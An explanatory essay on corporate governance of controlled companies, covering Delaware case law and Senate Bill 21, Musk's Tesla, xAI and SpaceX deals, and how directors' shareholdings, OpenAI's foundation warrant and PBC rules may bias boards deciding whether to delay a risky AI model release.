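Bebchuk and Hamdani propose a few "enhanced-independence" directors who answer to stockholders other than the controller. In the mildest version, the controller nominates these directors, but the other stockholders can veto their appointment, reappointment or removal. In the strongest, the other stockholders elect them without the controller's consent. In Israel, both sides must accept a new director of this kind, but the other stockholders can then re-elect that director over the controller's objection, for up to three terms of three years.

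A company would need at least two directors whom outside stockholders could elect or veto, and these directors would have to approve any deal in which the controller had a conflict. They would remain a minority of the board and have no special power over ordinary business. In 2012, Google wanted to issue nonvoting shares so that it could raise money without weakening its founders' control. A committee of independent directors negotiated the terms and approved the plan. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that this approval would have meant more if outside stockholders had been able to elect or veto two of the directors.

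Limiting the special directors to conflicted deals answers much of the objection critics might raise, that investors buy shares in a founder's company because they want the founder to run it. But Bebchuk and Hamdani admit that it is often hard to say which deals are conflicted. If a founder moves an AI company's computing to data centres that he owns, for example, he is making a business decision and dealing with himself at the same time.

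Another objection is that directors with different backers will trust each other less. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that harmony isn't desirable when the controller and the other owners have opposing interests. Small investors might also not bother to vote, though large funds and activist investors make this less of a problem in the United States. A large outside investor might use its favoured director to win benefits for itself, but that director would still need support from most of the other outside stockholders, and the rules could also require the director to be independent of that investor.

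### A committee and a vote

Delaware's courts looked for ways to protect minority stockholders (those other than the controller) without changing how directors are elected. They developed most of the rules in cases about buyouts, in which a controller buys all the shares he doesn't already own. The controller wants a low price and has great influence over the board that is supposed to seek a high one, so judges applied the entire fairness standard.

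In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court held that approval by an independent committee, or by a vote of the minority stockholders, only shifted the burden of proof. The stockholder who sued then had to show that the deal was unfair. Judges still rarely dismissed such cases early, so controllers faced long and expensive litigation even after using one of these protections.

The court offered controllers more in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014). A buyout would get the lenient business judgment rule if it met six conditions, which the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) restates:

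- The controller makes the deal depend on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the minority stockholders.
- The committee is independent.
- It can choose its own advisers and refuse the deal for good.
- It takes proper care in negotiating a fair price.
- The minority stockholders know the important facts when they vote.
- Nobody coerces them.

Each protection makes up for a weakness in the other. A committee can bargain over the price, but its members may want to please the controller. The minority stockholders don't depend on him, but there are too many of them to negotiate, so they can only accept or reject the committee's deal. In the 2024 *Match* case, the court extended these conditions to any deal that gave a controller a benefit the other stockholders didn't share.

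### What happened to buyout prices

Researchers have been able to study these protections because, from 2001, Delaware courts treated two kinds of buyout differently, though both left the controller owning the whole company. Courts applied entire fairness to mergers but generally deferred to the deal when the controller made a tender offer, in which he asks stockholders directly to sell him their shares.

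*Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (Subramanian, 2007) found that minority stockholders gained significantly less from tender offers than from mergers, measured by how much their shares rose relative to the market around the announcement.

*The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2015) examined 146 buyouts announced between 2001 and 2013. It split the buyouts at 2005, when Strine suggested in the *Cox* case that courts should defer to either kind of buyout only if it had both a committee and a minority vote.

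Before *Cox*, controllers raised their first offer by an average of 20% in mergers but only 9% in tender offers. Premiums over the earlier market price were also higher in mergers. After *Cox*, neither difference was statistically significant, and the share of mergers that required a vote of the minority shareholders rose from 33% to 50%.

Nearly all the buyouts of both kinds had a special committee, so having a committee can't explain why mergers paid more before 2005. More likely, a committee could bargain harder when a controller who ignored it would face a strict judge. But controllers chose which kind of buyout to use, so the comparison isn't a true experiment. Subramanian had also given an affidavit for the stockholders who sued in *Cox*, so he was not a neutral observer of that case.

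Other results are more favorable to controllers. In *Shareholder Wealth Effects and Bid Negotiation in Freeze-Out Deals*, Bates, Lemmon and Linck (2005) found that minority stockholders received more than their proportional share of the gains from buyouts, and concluded that the law and economic incentives were already enough to deter self-dealing.

The evidence that a minority vote raises the price further is weak. According to *Controlling Shareholders*, research by Restrepo in 2021 found that such votes became much more common after *M&F Worldwide*, but premiums did not change significantly. A vote could still discourage controllers from proposing very bad deals, but data on proposed deals would not show that effect. Another Delaware judge, Travis Laster, noted that strict rules tend to bring stockholders higher premiums but fewer buyouts.

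Controllers have recently been less willing to offer minority shareholders a vote on buyouts. Restrepo and Subramanian (2026), in *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative*, report that the share of buyouts with such a vote fell from about 80% to 45% after three court decisions in 2022 and 2023 unintentionally made votes less attractive. Some controllers may also fear that activist investors will buy shares and threaten to block the deal unless they get a better price.

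### Senate Bill 21

Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which made the March 2025 changes to section 144, also made it much easier to protect a controlling shareholder's deals from legal challenge, except for buyouts.

| What protects a controller's deal from strict review | Court rulings up to 2024 | Since Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyout of the minority stockholders | Committee and vote | Committee and vote |
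| Any other deal that benefits the controller | Committee and vote | Committee or vote |
| Independence of the committee | Every member must be independent | The board must find every member disinterested, but the approval can stand if a court later disagrees about one |
| Vote required | Majority of the minority's shares | Majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders |
| Smallest stake that can amount to control | No fixed minimum | One-third of the votes, together with power over management |

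In the invented case of Larkfield AI, suppose Ana Ruiz held 60% of the votes as well as her stake in Calder, the data-centre company. Under the *Match* ruling, the contract with Calder would have needed a committee and a vote to escape strict review. Now a committee of two directors is enough, and Ruiz can choose both when she elects the board. The committee must have the power to reject the contract and must meet section 144's usual conditions on disclosure and good faith.

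The new voting rule matters even for buyouts because it counts only the shares that are voted. If minority stockholders own 100 million shares but vote only 60 million, just over 30 million votes can now approve the deal, while a majority of all the minority's shares would be more than 50 million. Open Casebook calls the new buyout rule a "watered-down version" of the earlier protections.

Senate Bill 21 also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence. A listed company's directors are presumed disinterested if they pass the stock exchange's test. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) calls this presumption "heightened". A stockholder can overcome it only with substantial and specific facts showing a material interest or relationship.

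The board must also apply the exchange's test to the director's ties with the controller, as if the controller were the company. This would exclude someone the controller had recently employed, but not necessarily an old friend. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the fact that the controller nominated or voted for a director is not, by itself, evidence that the director lacks independence. Bebchuk and Hamdani see the controller's power over directors' seats as the main problem.

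### The challenge to the law

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of the energy company Clearway, challenged the law six weeks after the governor signed it. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid its majority stockholder for an interest in an Idaho wind project, in a deal priced at $107 million that closed at $117 million. Most of Clearway's directors had conflicts, but they had appointed a committee they considered independent. The minority stockholders did not vote on the deal. Before the new law, the committee's approval would at most have shifted the burden of proof, but now it could end the case.

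Rutledge argued that Delaware's constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery a minimum of power to remedy unfair conduct, and that the legislature had taken some of that power away. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such cases and decide whether a deal had met the new conditions. The legislature had only changed the rules for deciding those cases, as it had done before. The Supreme Court also allowed the law to cover earlier deals, unless somebody had sued over them by February 17, 2025.

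Supporters of the law wanted to stop companies from leaving Delaware. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that the law is widely seen as an attempt to win back companies that were considering a move because of recent court decisions. Potter Anderson, the firm that defended the law for the state, says officials also wanted to protect the fees Delaware earns from companies.

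Supporters can also argue that the old rules were unpredictable. Pollman and Will (2025) explain that courts had come to treat some directors and officers with small stakes as controlling stockholders. A company could skip the protections because it thought it had no controller, and learn years later that a judge disagreed.

The argument against the law is that it relies most on directors when their independence is most doubtful. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections* says that minority stockholders now have "a much steeper hill to climb" if they sue. Restrepo and Subramanian favour requiring both a committee and a vote in buyouts because together they make the buyout resemble a deal between strangers. The same reasoning applies when a company buys a business from its controller, but only one of these protections is now needed in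 such deals. The ruling doesn't settle this argument because the judges decided only whether the legislature had the power to pass the law.

Stockholders can still win if the process was bad enough. In one decision under the amended section 144, published by Delaware Courts, a judge refused to apply the new protections at an early stage because the stockholders appeared to have voted on misleading information. The judge let the case continue against a conflicted chief executive and a director who had secretly negotiated a consulting job, but dismissed the claims against the other directors.

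### Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla

In 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk options to buy shares in 12 instalments, each for 1% of the company, if Tesla met a series of targets. Tesla had met all of them by early 2023 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*). The options were worth about $56 billion when the trial court ruled in 2024.

Musk had an obvious conflict of interest because the pay was his. The directors on the board's pay committee negotiated for Tesla, and a majority of disinterested stockholders approved the result. Tesla had therefore formally used both independent directors and a stockholder vote.

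The trial judge, Kathaleen McCormick, found that neither had worked. She ruled in January 2024 that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of this grant, although he owned only about 22% of it. The chair of the pay committee, Ira Ehrenpreis, had known him for about 15 years. Another member, Antonio Gracias, had done business with him for even longer and had gone on holiday with his family. Tesla had told stockholders that its key directors were independent, so the stockholders were not properly informed when they voted. McCormick cancelled the grant. Stockholders voted for it again that June, knowing about her ruling, but she did not change her decision.

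The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay in full on December 19, 2025. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the justices had "varying views on liability" and ruled only on the remedy. They held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because a court may cancel a deal only if it can return everyone to their earlier position. Musk had already done the work and would have received nothing for it.

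Bell, Kristy and Grasso report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* that the stockholder who sued on Tesla's behalf won $1 in damages. The justices did not rule on whether Musk controlled Tesla or whether its directors were independent. McCormick's findings therefore remain a detailed account of how a founder can influence his own pay, but Musk kept the pay package.

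Senate Bill 21 would now prevent a Delaware court from treating a 22% owner as a controlling stockholder. A stockholder could still argue that individual directors had conflicts, or that Tesla had misled the people who voted. But the change matters little in practice to Tesla, which reincorporated in Texas in 2024.

### Tesla's investment in xAI

In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, the AI company Musk founded and controlled. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site critical of the arrangement, Musk owned roughly 18% of Tesla and a much larger share of xAI. This gave him a reason to favour a high price. If Tesla overpaid by $100 million and Musk owned half of xAI, he would lose about $18 million through his Tesla shares and gain about $50 million through xAI.

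The decision belonged to Tesla's board. In November 2025 the stockholders had voted on a proposal that the board authorise an investment in xAI. More shares voted for it than against, but many abstained. This vote was much weaker than the one in *M&F Worldwide*, because it did not bind the board and came before there was a price to judge.

A lawsuit mentioned by Electrek accused Musk of using Tesla's money to support his private companies. Such suits are harder to bring in Texas, where a listed company can now require stockholders to own a minimum stake of up to 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf. Tesla has set its minimum at 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of shares, far more than most pension funds could hold in a single company.

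### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

Within weeks xAI had merged into Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk controlled both companies, which signed the agreement on January 31, 2026, and completed the merger two days later. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima (2026), SpaceX's board valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, and xAI's board valued xAI at $250 billion. The owners of xAI therefore received about 20% of the combined company.

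Morgan Stanley worked for both sides of the deal between SpaceX and xAI. It estimated that SpaceX could be worth up to $1.26 trillion and xAI up to $294 billion, but did not give a fairness opinion, which is a formal statement that the price is fair to a company's stockholders. These opinions are less common when both companies are private.

A modest error in these values would have shifted a lot of money between investors. If xAI was really worth $200 billion, its owners contributed a sixth of the combined value but received a fifth of the shares, which would have gained them about $40 billion at the expense of SpaceX's other investors. Some of those other investors did think xAI's investors had received too much. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's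 other businesses.

The numbers don't prove that the terms were unfair. The top of Morgan Stanley's range would have given xAI's owners 19%, very close to what they got. If SpaceX had been valued at $800 billion, its target in a recent share sale, and xAI at the same $250 billion, xAI's owners would have received about 24%. But nobody who was clearly independent of Musk appears to have bargained for SpaceX's other investors, so those investors could not know whether a tougher negotiator would have got them more.

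The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) cites the columnist Matt Levine, who says that if both companies were listed, the merger would ordinarily involve an independent special committee, outside advisers, fairness opinions, a stockholder vote and, very probably, a lawsuit. Delaware's rules on controlling stockholders did not apply, since SpaceX is a Texas company and xAI was incorporated in Nevada. Ross Gerber, who has invested in several of Musk's companies, told the *Journal*, "if you don't like it, you leave". Leaving is harder at a private company because its shares may have few buyers.

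The merger also affected Tesla's stockholders. Miller (2026), in *Tesla's Conversion of xAI Investment into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO*, reports that in March regulators allowed Tesla to exchange its xAI investment for a small stake in SpaceX. Tesla's stockholders came to own part of SpaceX on terms that SpaceX and xAI had set between themselves. They may well profit, as investors in Musk's earlier deals often have.

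### The exemption for controlled companies

Stock exchanges exempt controlled companies, where one person or group holds most of the votes, from the rule that a majority of directors must be independent. These companies also don't need fully independent committees for pay and nominations, though they still need an independent audit committee. A controlling owner can supervise the managers directly, but the exemption doesn't protect the other stockholders from that owner.

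Meta qualifies for the exemption because Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, giving him a majority of the votes although he owns less than a fifth of the company. Most of Meta's directors still counted as independent in 2025. Zuckerberg could replace any of them whether or not Meta used the exemption, so it makes less difference there than it might seem to. Anthropic's founders will hold a similar majority on most matters, although a trust elects most of its directors.

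Musk has about 79% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Electrek, so it also counts as a controlled company. While preparing to go public, SpaceX still planned a committee for pay and nominations. A table of directors published by KFGO lists Ira Ehrenpreis as the expected chair. He joined SpaceX's board in February 2026 and also sits on Tesla's. SpaceX reviewed his ties to Tesla and decided that he met Nasdaq's standard of independence. Ehrenpreis had led Tesla's pay committee when it negotiated the 2018 grant, and McCormick had found him too close to Musk to bargain properly.

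## Why do the tools weaken when the company's own success is the conflicting interest?

In each of Musk's deals, he stood to gain at some investors' expense, so they had a reason to object. A decision to release a risky AI model may have no such opponents inside the company. If the release raises the share price, the founders, independent directors and outside investors all gain, while most of the people it might harm own no shares and have no vote.

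Each tool relies on someone who does not share the conflicting interest. Recusal requires at least one unconflicted director to remain, but the whole board may own shares. Disclosure requires someone who can and will act on it, but investors who learn that the directors want a higher share price will mostly be pleased. Being independent of managers does not reduce what a director gains when the shares rise.

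Companies often pay directors partly in shares, or require them to own some, so that directors will want what investors want. Meta requires non-employee directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock and employee directors to own at least $4 million, according to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). Owning shares encourages directors to watch managers closely, but it also gives them a reason to favor profit even at other people's expense.

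### Delaying a release

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is ready to release a new model, but its safety staff want several more months to fix a fault. Waiting would cut the company's value by 4%, or $20 billion. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost outsiders $5 trillion, and waiting would remove that risk. The expected harm from releasing now (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $50 billion. Even if rivals gain none of the $20 billion the company loses, the expected benefit of waiting exceeds its cost by $30 billion.

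A director with $5 million in shares loses $200,000 if the board delays. If the disaster's cost fell evenly on the world's eight billion people, the director would lose $625, so avoiding a 1% chance of the disaster would be worth $6.25 to the director.

Making the company pay for the damage would narrow this gap but not close it. The company can't pay out more than it is worth, so a disaster would cost its owners at most $500 billion, a tenth of the harm. At a 1% chance of disaster, their expected loss is $5 billion, a quarter of what the delay would cost them. The director's expected loss from releasing the model is $50,000, compared with $200,000 from waiting.

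Suppose the board has nine members. The chief executive owns $2 billion of shares and would lose $80 million from a delay, while the other eight own $5 million each. Asking the chief executive to leave before they discuss the release removes the person with the most at stake and may let the others speak more freely, but each of them would still lose $200,000 from a delay. If all eight recuse themselves too, nobody is left to decide. Telling investors about the directors' shares would not help much, because a delay would also cost investors 4% of the value of their shares.

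The eight directors may still vote to delay. A rich director may hardly notice $200,000, and many people would give up far more to avoid a 1% chance of a catastrophe. But they would be voting against their financial interest, and none of the three tools changes that interest.

### When owners and the public agree

Owners and the public sometimes want the same thing. The table changes one or two numbers at a time and assumes that the company pays for as much of the harm as it can.

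| Version of the example | Cost of delay | Expected harm to outsiders | Expected cost of liability | Owners prefer | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $20 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | Release | Delay |
| Chance of disaster is 5% | $20 billion | $250 billion | $25 billion | Delay | Delay |
| Delay costs only 0.5% of value | $2.5 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | Delay | Delay |
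| Harm is $400 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | Release | Release |
| Harm is $400 billion, chance is 10% | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | Delay | Delay |
| Harm is $50 trillion | $20 billion | $500 billion | $5 billion | Release | Delay |

If the company could pay for all the harm, its owners would make the same choice as someone who counted everybody's losses. The choices can differ when the harm exceeds the company's value. Owners then gain from delay only if the chance of disaster is greater than the percentage of the company's value that delay would cost, which is 4% in the original example. If everyone's losses are counted, delay is worthwhile at any chance above 0.4%. Between those two figures, directors who own shares stand to gain from a release that does more harm than good.

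The example leaves out what customers lose by waiting. If a delay meant they lost more than $30 billion in useful work or medical advances, release would be the better choice overall. So a board may be right to release a risky model, but directors who own shares would find it hard to convince outsiders that they weighed the question fairly.

### A lawsuit over Meta directors' shares

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, asked a Delaware court to treat directors' shares in their own company as a conflict of interest. He argued that most investors spread their money across many companies, so they lose if Meta makes money by damaging the wider economy. But Meta's directors had much of their wealth in Meta. In June 2022, for example, Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, had about 17% of her net worth in its shares. McRitchie said the directors should therefore have to prove that their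 decisions were entirely fair.

His complaint drew on leaked documents. It alleged that Meta's own research linked heavier Instagram use to worse body image in one in three teenage girls, and that the company did not act because young users were vital to its revenue. It also alleged that Meta considered harm to society only when it threatened Meta itself.

The judge, Travis Laster, assumed these allegations were true but dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of a share of the whole economy. On this view, a director who wants Meta to prosper has the loyalty the law requires. Laster acknowledged that a company can profit by leaving others to bear its costs, as a polluting factory does, but said that measures such as regulation and taxes can deal with this. He added that a company could write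 a duty to diversified investors into its charter.

Even if McRitchie had won, diversified investors would only partly protect the public. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the one in the example. A delay would cost the fund $200 million. If a fifth of the $5 trillion in harm fell on listed companies, delay would save the fund an expected $100 million, so the fund would still be better off with release. It would be better off with delay only if more than 40% of the harm fell on listed companies. Deaths, illness or damage to political institutions might hurt those companies much less than they hurt everyone else.

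### Section 365(c)

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a wider duty than Meta's directors, but their shares give them a personal stake in only one of the three interests they must balance, the stockholders'. Under Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning the company's stock "shall not alone" create a conflict of interest in a decision that balances these interests, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation.

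The exception would cover a director who owns preferred shares and votes on a sale that repays those shares first, but it would not normally cover one whose ordinary shares rise in value along with all the others. If the company in the example were a PBC, a court would not treat the eight directors as conflicted merely because each had $5 million at stake.

The law's lenient standard protects a balancing decision only if it is "disinterested". When Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, the law left it unclear whether a director who owned stock could meet that condition, according to Freshfields' *New DGCL amendments and market developments continue to shift balance*. Amendments in 2020 made clear that such a director could. The state's bar association proposed the amendments, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), and they also let companies become PBCs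 with the approval of a simple majority of stockholders instead of two-thirds.

The rule has a good practical justification. Start-ups often pay people in shares because they are short of cash. If those shares counted as a conflict, stockholders could challenge almost any decision that affected both profit and the public. Companies might then avoid the PBC form, or leave decisions about their mission to people with no stake in the business and little knowledge of it.

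These reasons explain why the law doesn't treat the shares as a conflict, but the shares may still affect a director's judgment. The legislature was protecting directors from lawsuits by stockholders, who would rarely sue over decisions that made them money.

Section 365(c) also protects directors who get the balance wrong. If they have no other conflict and the company's charter doesn't set a stricter standard, their failure doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a company free directors from damages and pay their legal costs. OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute by telling directors to consider only the mission on safety matters, but it doesn't remove their financial interests.

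The judge in *Drakes Landing* did not test how far the section reaches, because the stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, note that the judge left open whether courts might review the balance more strictly when control of a PBC changes hands. They advise PBC boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. Keeping this record might make directors think harder about outsiders, but careful lawyers could also write one for a decision the board had already made.

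### OpenAI's foundation and its warrant

Letting a nonprofit choose the directors does not fully remove the conflict if the nonprofit owns much of the company. The nonprofit has no stockholders to enrich, but it still gains from the company's success. A restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 gave its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the for-profit company, worth roughly $130 billion. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, explained that the stake would become more valuable as the company succeeded and would pay for the foundation's charitable work. A month earlier, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, had written that the nonprofit would "share directly in its success".

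The nonprofit already had some financial interest in the company's success under the earlier structure. It reportedly held about 2% of the business and had a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had challenged OpenAI's plans. But the new stake gave the foundation much more to lose from an ordinary fall in the company's value.

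Nearly all of the foundation's wealth now depends on OpenAI. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A 4% fall in the value of the equity alone would cost it $5.6 billion. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

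The foundation also received a warrant that gives it a right to additional shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. To reach that target, the shares must grow by an average of about 16.6% a year. If a pause stopped them from rising for one year, they would have to grow by about 17.9% a year over the other 14.

Even a difference of 1.3 percentage points a year could affect a decision about safety, because the warrant pays all or nothing. Shares that reached 9.9 times their starting value by the deadline would earn the foundation no extra stake. The pressure would be greatest if the shares were close to the target late in the period. At 8.5 times their starting value with a year left, they would need to rise another 18%, and a delay of a few months could cost the foundation the whole warrant. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would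 favour speed and bias the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the foundation's board that can halt a model's release.

OpenAI's growth since then has probably eased this pressure. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion in September 2026, while OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion. The foundation's original stake implied a value of about $500 billion. If the share price had risen as fast as the company's value, then at $1.2 trillion it would still need to rise about 10.7% a year over the remaining 14 years, or 11.6% a year over 13 years if it didn't rise in the first. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because part of the new valuation is money that investors have put in, which does not raise the price of each share.

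Unlike a director's personal gains, the foundation's gains must go to charity. A foundation director who votes for release may sincerely believe the money will do more good than the delay would. That makes the vote more defensible, but it may also make the bias harder for the director to notice.

### Do disasters cost companies enough?

Companies lose money when their products hurt people, so their owners have a reason to care about safety, and for smaller accidents that reason can be very strong. Suppose the fault in the model had a 20% chance of costing users $10 billion and driving away business worth $150 billion. Releasing the model would then cost the owners an expected $30 billion, so they would prefer the $20 billion delay, even though the expected harm to users is only $2 billion. The fall in workplace injuries after companies added independent directors is consistent with this reasoning.

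The same reasoning fails for very large disasters, because owners can't lose more than their company is worth. In the original example, a disaster would wipe out the whole company, and the owners still prefer release. They have even less reason to wait if the harm would be hard to trace to their model, or would appear years after they had sold their shares. Banks, chemical companies and aircraft makers have faced similar choices, and their history is a better guide to how often owners take the risk.

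Directors also have reputations to protect. Suppose the director with $5 million in shares would lose future jobs and standing worth $10 million after a disaster. A 1% chance of that adds $100,000 to the $50,000 expected loss on the shares, but the total is still less than the $200,000 cost of delay. A director with the same reputation but only $1 million in shares would lose $40,000 from a delay and an expected $110,000 from a release, and so would be better off waiting. Reputation can therefore restrain directors with modest holdings, but it would hardly restrain the chief executive, whose reputation would have to be worth about $6 billion before the expected loss from a release, including the loss on shares, matched the $80 million cost of delay.

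Personal liability adds only limited protection. Victims can sue the company for the damage itself, but they can't sue a PBC's directors over the balancing duty, and charters commonly protect directors who were merely careless. A director who faced a real risk of paying victims personally would be more cautious. But no director could pay more than a tiny part of a $5 trillion loss, and the threat might deter good candidates from joining the board.

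The strongest defence of the foundation's stake is that commercial success can pay for safety work. OpenAI said the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which Taylor described as maximising the benefits of AI and minimising its risks. In the example, a foundation with a 26% stake would lose $5.2 billion from the delay, while release would expose outsiders to $50 billion of expected harm. If the company went ahead with the release and the foundation spent the entire $5.2 billion on safety, each dollar would have to prevent about $9.60 of harm to offset the expected harm from release.

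Good safety research might achieve that, so the defence is reasonable. But the same people would decide both whether the foundation's grants are that valuable and whether to accept the risk that funds them. OpenAI's commitment also covers health, so only part of the money would go to reducing risks from AI. Not For Private Gain warns that the foundation might avoid research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's own models, since such findings would cost the company money. It could also favour job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

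### Prestige and belief in the mission

Directors can have a personal interest in the company's success even if they own no shares. A seat on the board of a leading AI company brings status, invitations and influence over an important technology, and all of these shrink if the company falls behind. A director who has publicly praised the company's approach to safety may also find it embarrassing to vote for a delay that suggests the approach has failed. Conflict-of-interest forms rarely cover such interests, and a director can't get rid of them by selling, as they could with shares.

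Belief in the company's mission may be the hardest influence to guard against, because it can be correct. Many people join an AI company because they think it will be more careful than its rivals, and they may reasonably fear that a delay would send customers to a less careful one. Suppose the delay in the example would shift business to a rival whose model carried a 0.8% chance of the same disaster. The delay would then reduce the chance of disaster only from 1% to 0.8%, preventing $10 billion in expected harm instead of $50 billion. That is less than the $20 billion the company would lose.

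However, the same argument can be made for almost any release, and directors who want the company to lead will find it persuasive even when the rival is equally careful. Recusing everyone who believes in the mission would be absurd, since a charity would never recuse directors for believing in its purpose. A board can instead ask its members to say in advance what evidence, such as a particular test result, would make them stop, and ask someone outside the company to judge whether the rivals are less safe.

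OpenAI made an unusual promise in its charter of principles to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI first. The mission would then require the company to give up its own success. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required OpenAI to adopt these principles when it restructured, but that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

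### Flat fees and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to pay directors a flat cash fee and bar them from owning the company's shares. A director paid $300,000 a year in cash would not immediately lose money if the share price fell 4%. Anthropic does something similar for its trustees, who hold no stake in the company, but not for its board as a whole. But directors without shares have less reason to stop managers from wasting investors' money. A company could limit this problem by paying the directors who decide on safety entirely in cash and the rest partly in shares.

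Flat fees don't remove the conflict for directors who fear losing their seats. If a vote for delay raised the chance of removal by 20 percentage points, a director with three years left at $300,000 a year would lose an expected $180,000, almost as much as the director with $5 million in shares would lose. A fixed term that investors and managers could not cut short would remove most of that pressure, but it would also make it harder to remove a director who was bad at the job.

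Directors could also hold a fund that tracks the whole stock market. As Laster notes, this would have removed the conflict McRitchie complained of. It would make directors care about damage to other companies, but not about harm that doesn't affect share prices. Requiring directors to keep their own company's shares for ten years would do less, because in a disaster they could still lose no more than the value of those shares.

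None of these measures changes what the company's owners want. A government could change it by charging the company for the risk. In the example, a $50 billion tax on releasing the model before the safety staff fixed it would make waiting cheaper for every shareholder, including the chief executive. But to set the tax, officials would have to estimate the chance of disaster, which is 1% in the example, and the people who know most about the model work for the company.

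## What have boards elsewhere done when profit and public safety pulled apart?

Banks, chemical companies and aircraft makers have made decisions in which shareholders stood to keep the profit while people outside the company bore much of the risk. Most of these companies had respected outside directors, and some had committees or senior officers responsible for risk. Their history gives some idea of how such directors and officers act when caution is expensive, although none of these industries closely resembles AI.

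### Bank boards in the 2008 crisis

Banks mostly invest other people's money, so when a risky investment fails badly enough, much of the loss falls on lenders, deposit insurers and taxpayers. Directors loyal to shareholders may therefore accept more risk than is good for the public.

In *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) compared 296 large banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries. The firms' shares lost 29% on average between January 2007 and September 2008. Returns were about four percentage points lower for every ten percentage points more independent directors on the board. The study used a loose definition of independence, counting any director who was not a full-time employee.

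Erkens and colleagues found no significant link between board independence and two measures of risk before the crisis, which were how likely each firm had looked to default at the end of 2006 and how much its share price had moved in the three years before. This doesn't support one possible explanation, that independent directors had encouraged managers to gamble. Firms in which investment funds owned more of the shares had taken more risk, so the pressure to gamble may have come from the owners.

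A better explanation is that firms with more independent boards raised more money by selling new shares once the crisis had begun. Selling shares at a depressed price hurts existing owners because much of the benefit goes to lenders, who become more likely to be repaid. When firms announced these sales, their shares fell by about 2.3% relative to the market over three days, and the cost of insuring their debt against default also fell. When the researchers left out the 57 firms that had raised capital, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer significant.

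Firms that raised capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, though the evidence for this is weaker. The independent directors may therefore have done roughly what the public would have wanted by making their firms safer at the shareholders' expense. But regulators can intervene when a bank's capital runs low, so these directors could tell shareholders that the alternative was worse. Directors of an AI company who wanted to spend shareholders' money on safety would often have no such rule to cite.

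Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, scored large banks on how "shareholder-friendly" their boards were, based on features such as independence, committee membership, size and transparency. The shares of banks with high scores generally did worse in the crisis, even though conventional wisdom would have called those banks well governed.

Beltratti and Stulz studied 164 banks, each with more than $50 billion in assets, according to Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*. The worst-performing quarter of the banks gained an average of 39% in 2006, then lost 85% of their value during the crisis. The best-performing quarter gained 26%, then lost 15%. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that shareholder-friendly boards had pursued risks that shareholders rewarded, until those risks led to unexpectedly large losses.

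Stulz (2012), in *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, adds that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were already closer to default in 2006. He sees no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk. The 2006 result seems to conflict with the finding that independent boards had not taken more risk, perhaps because the index used to rate boards covers more than independence and the sample includes only banks. The full paper, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), reports that the banks with these boards also cut lending more during the crisis. That may have protected the banks, but it would have hurt businesses that needed loans.

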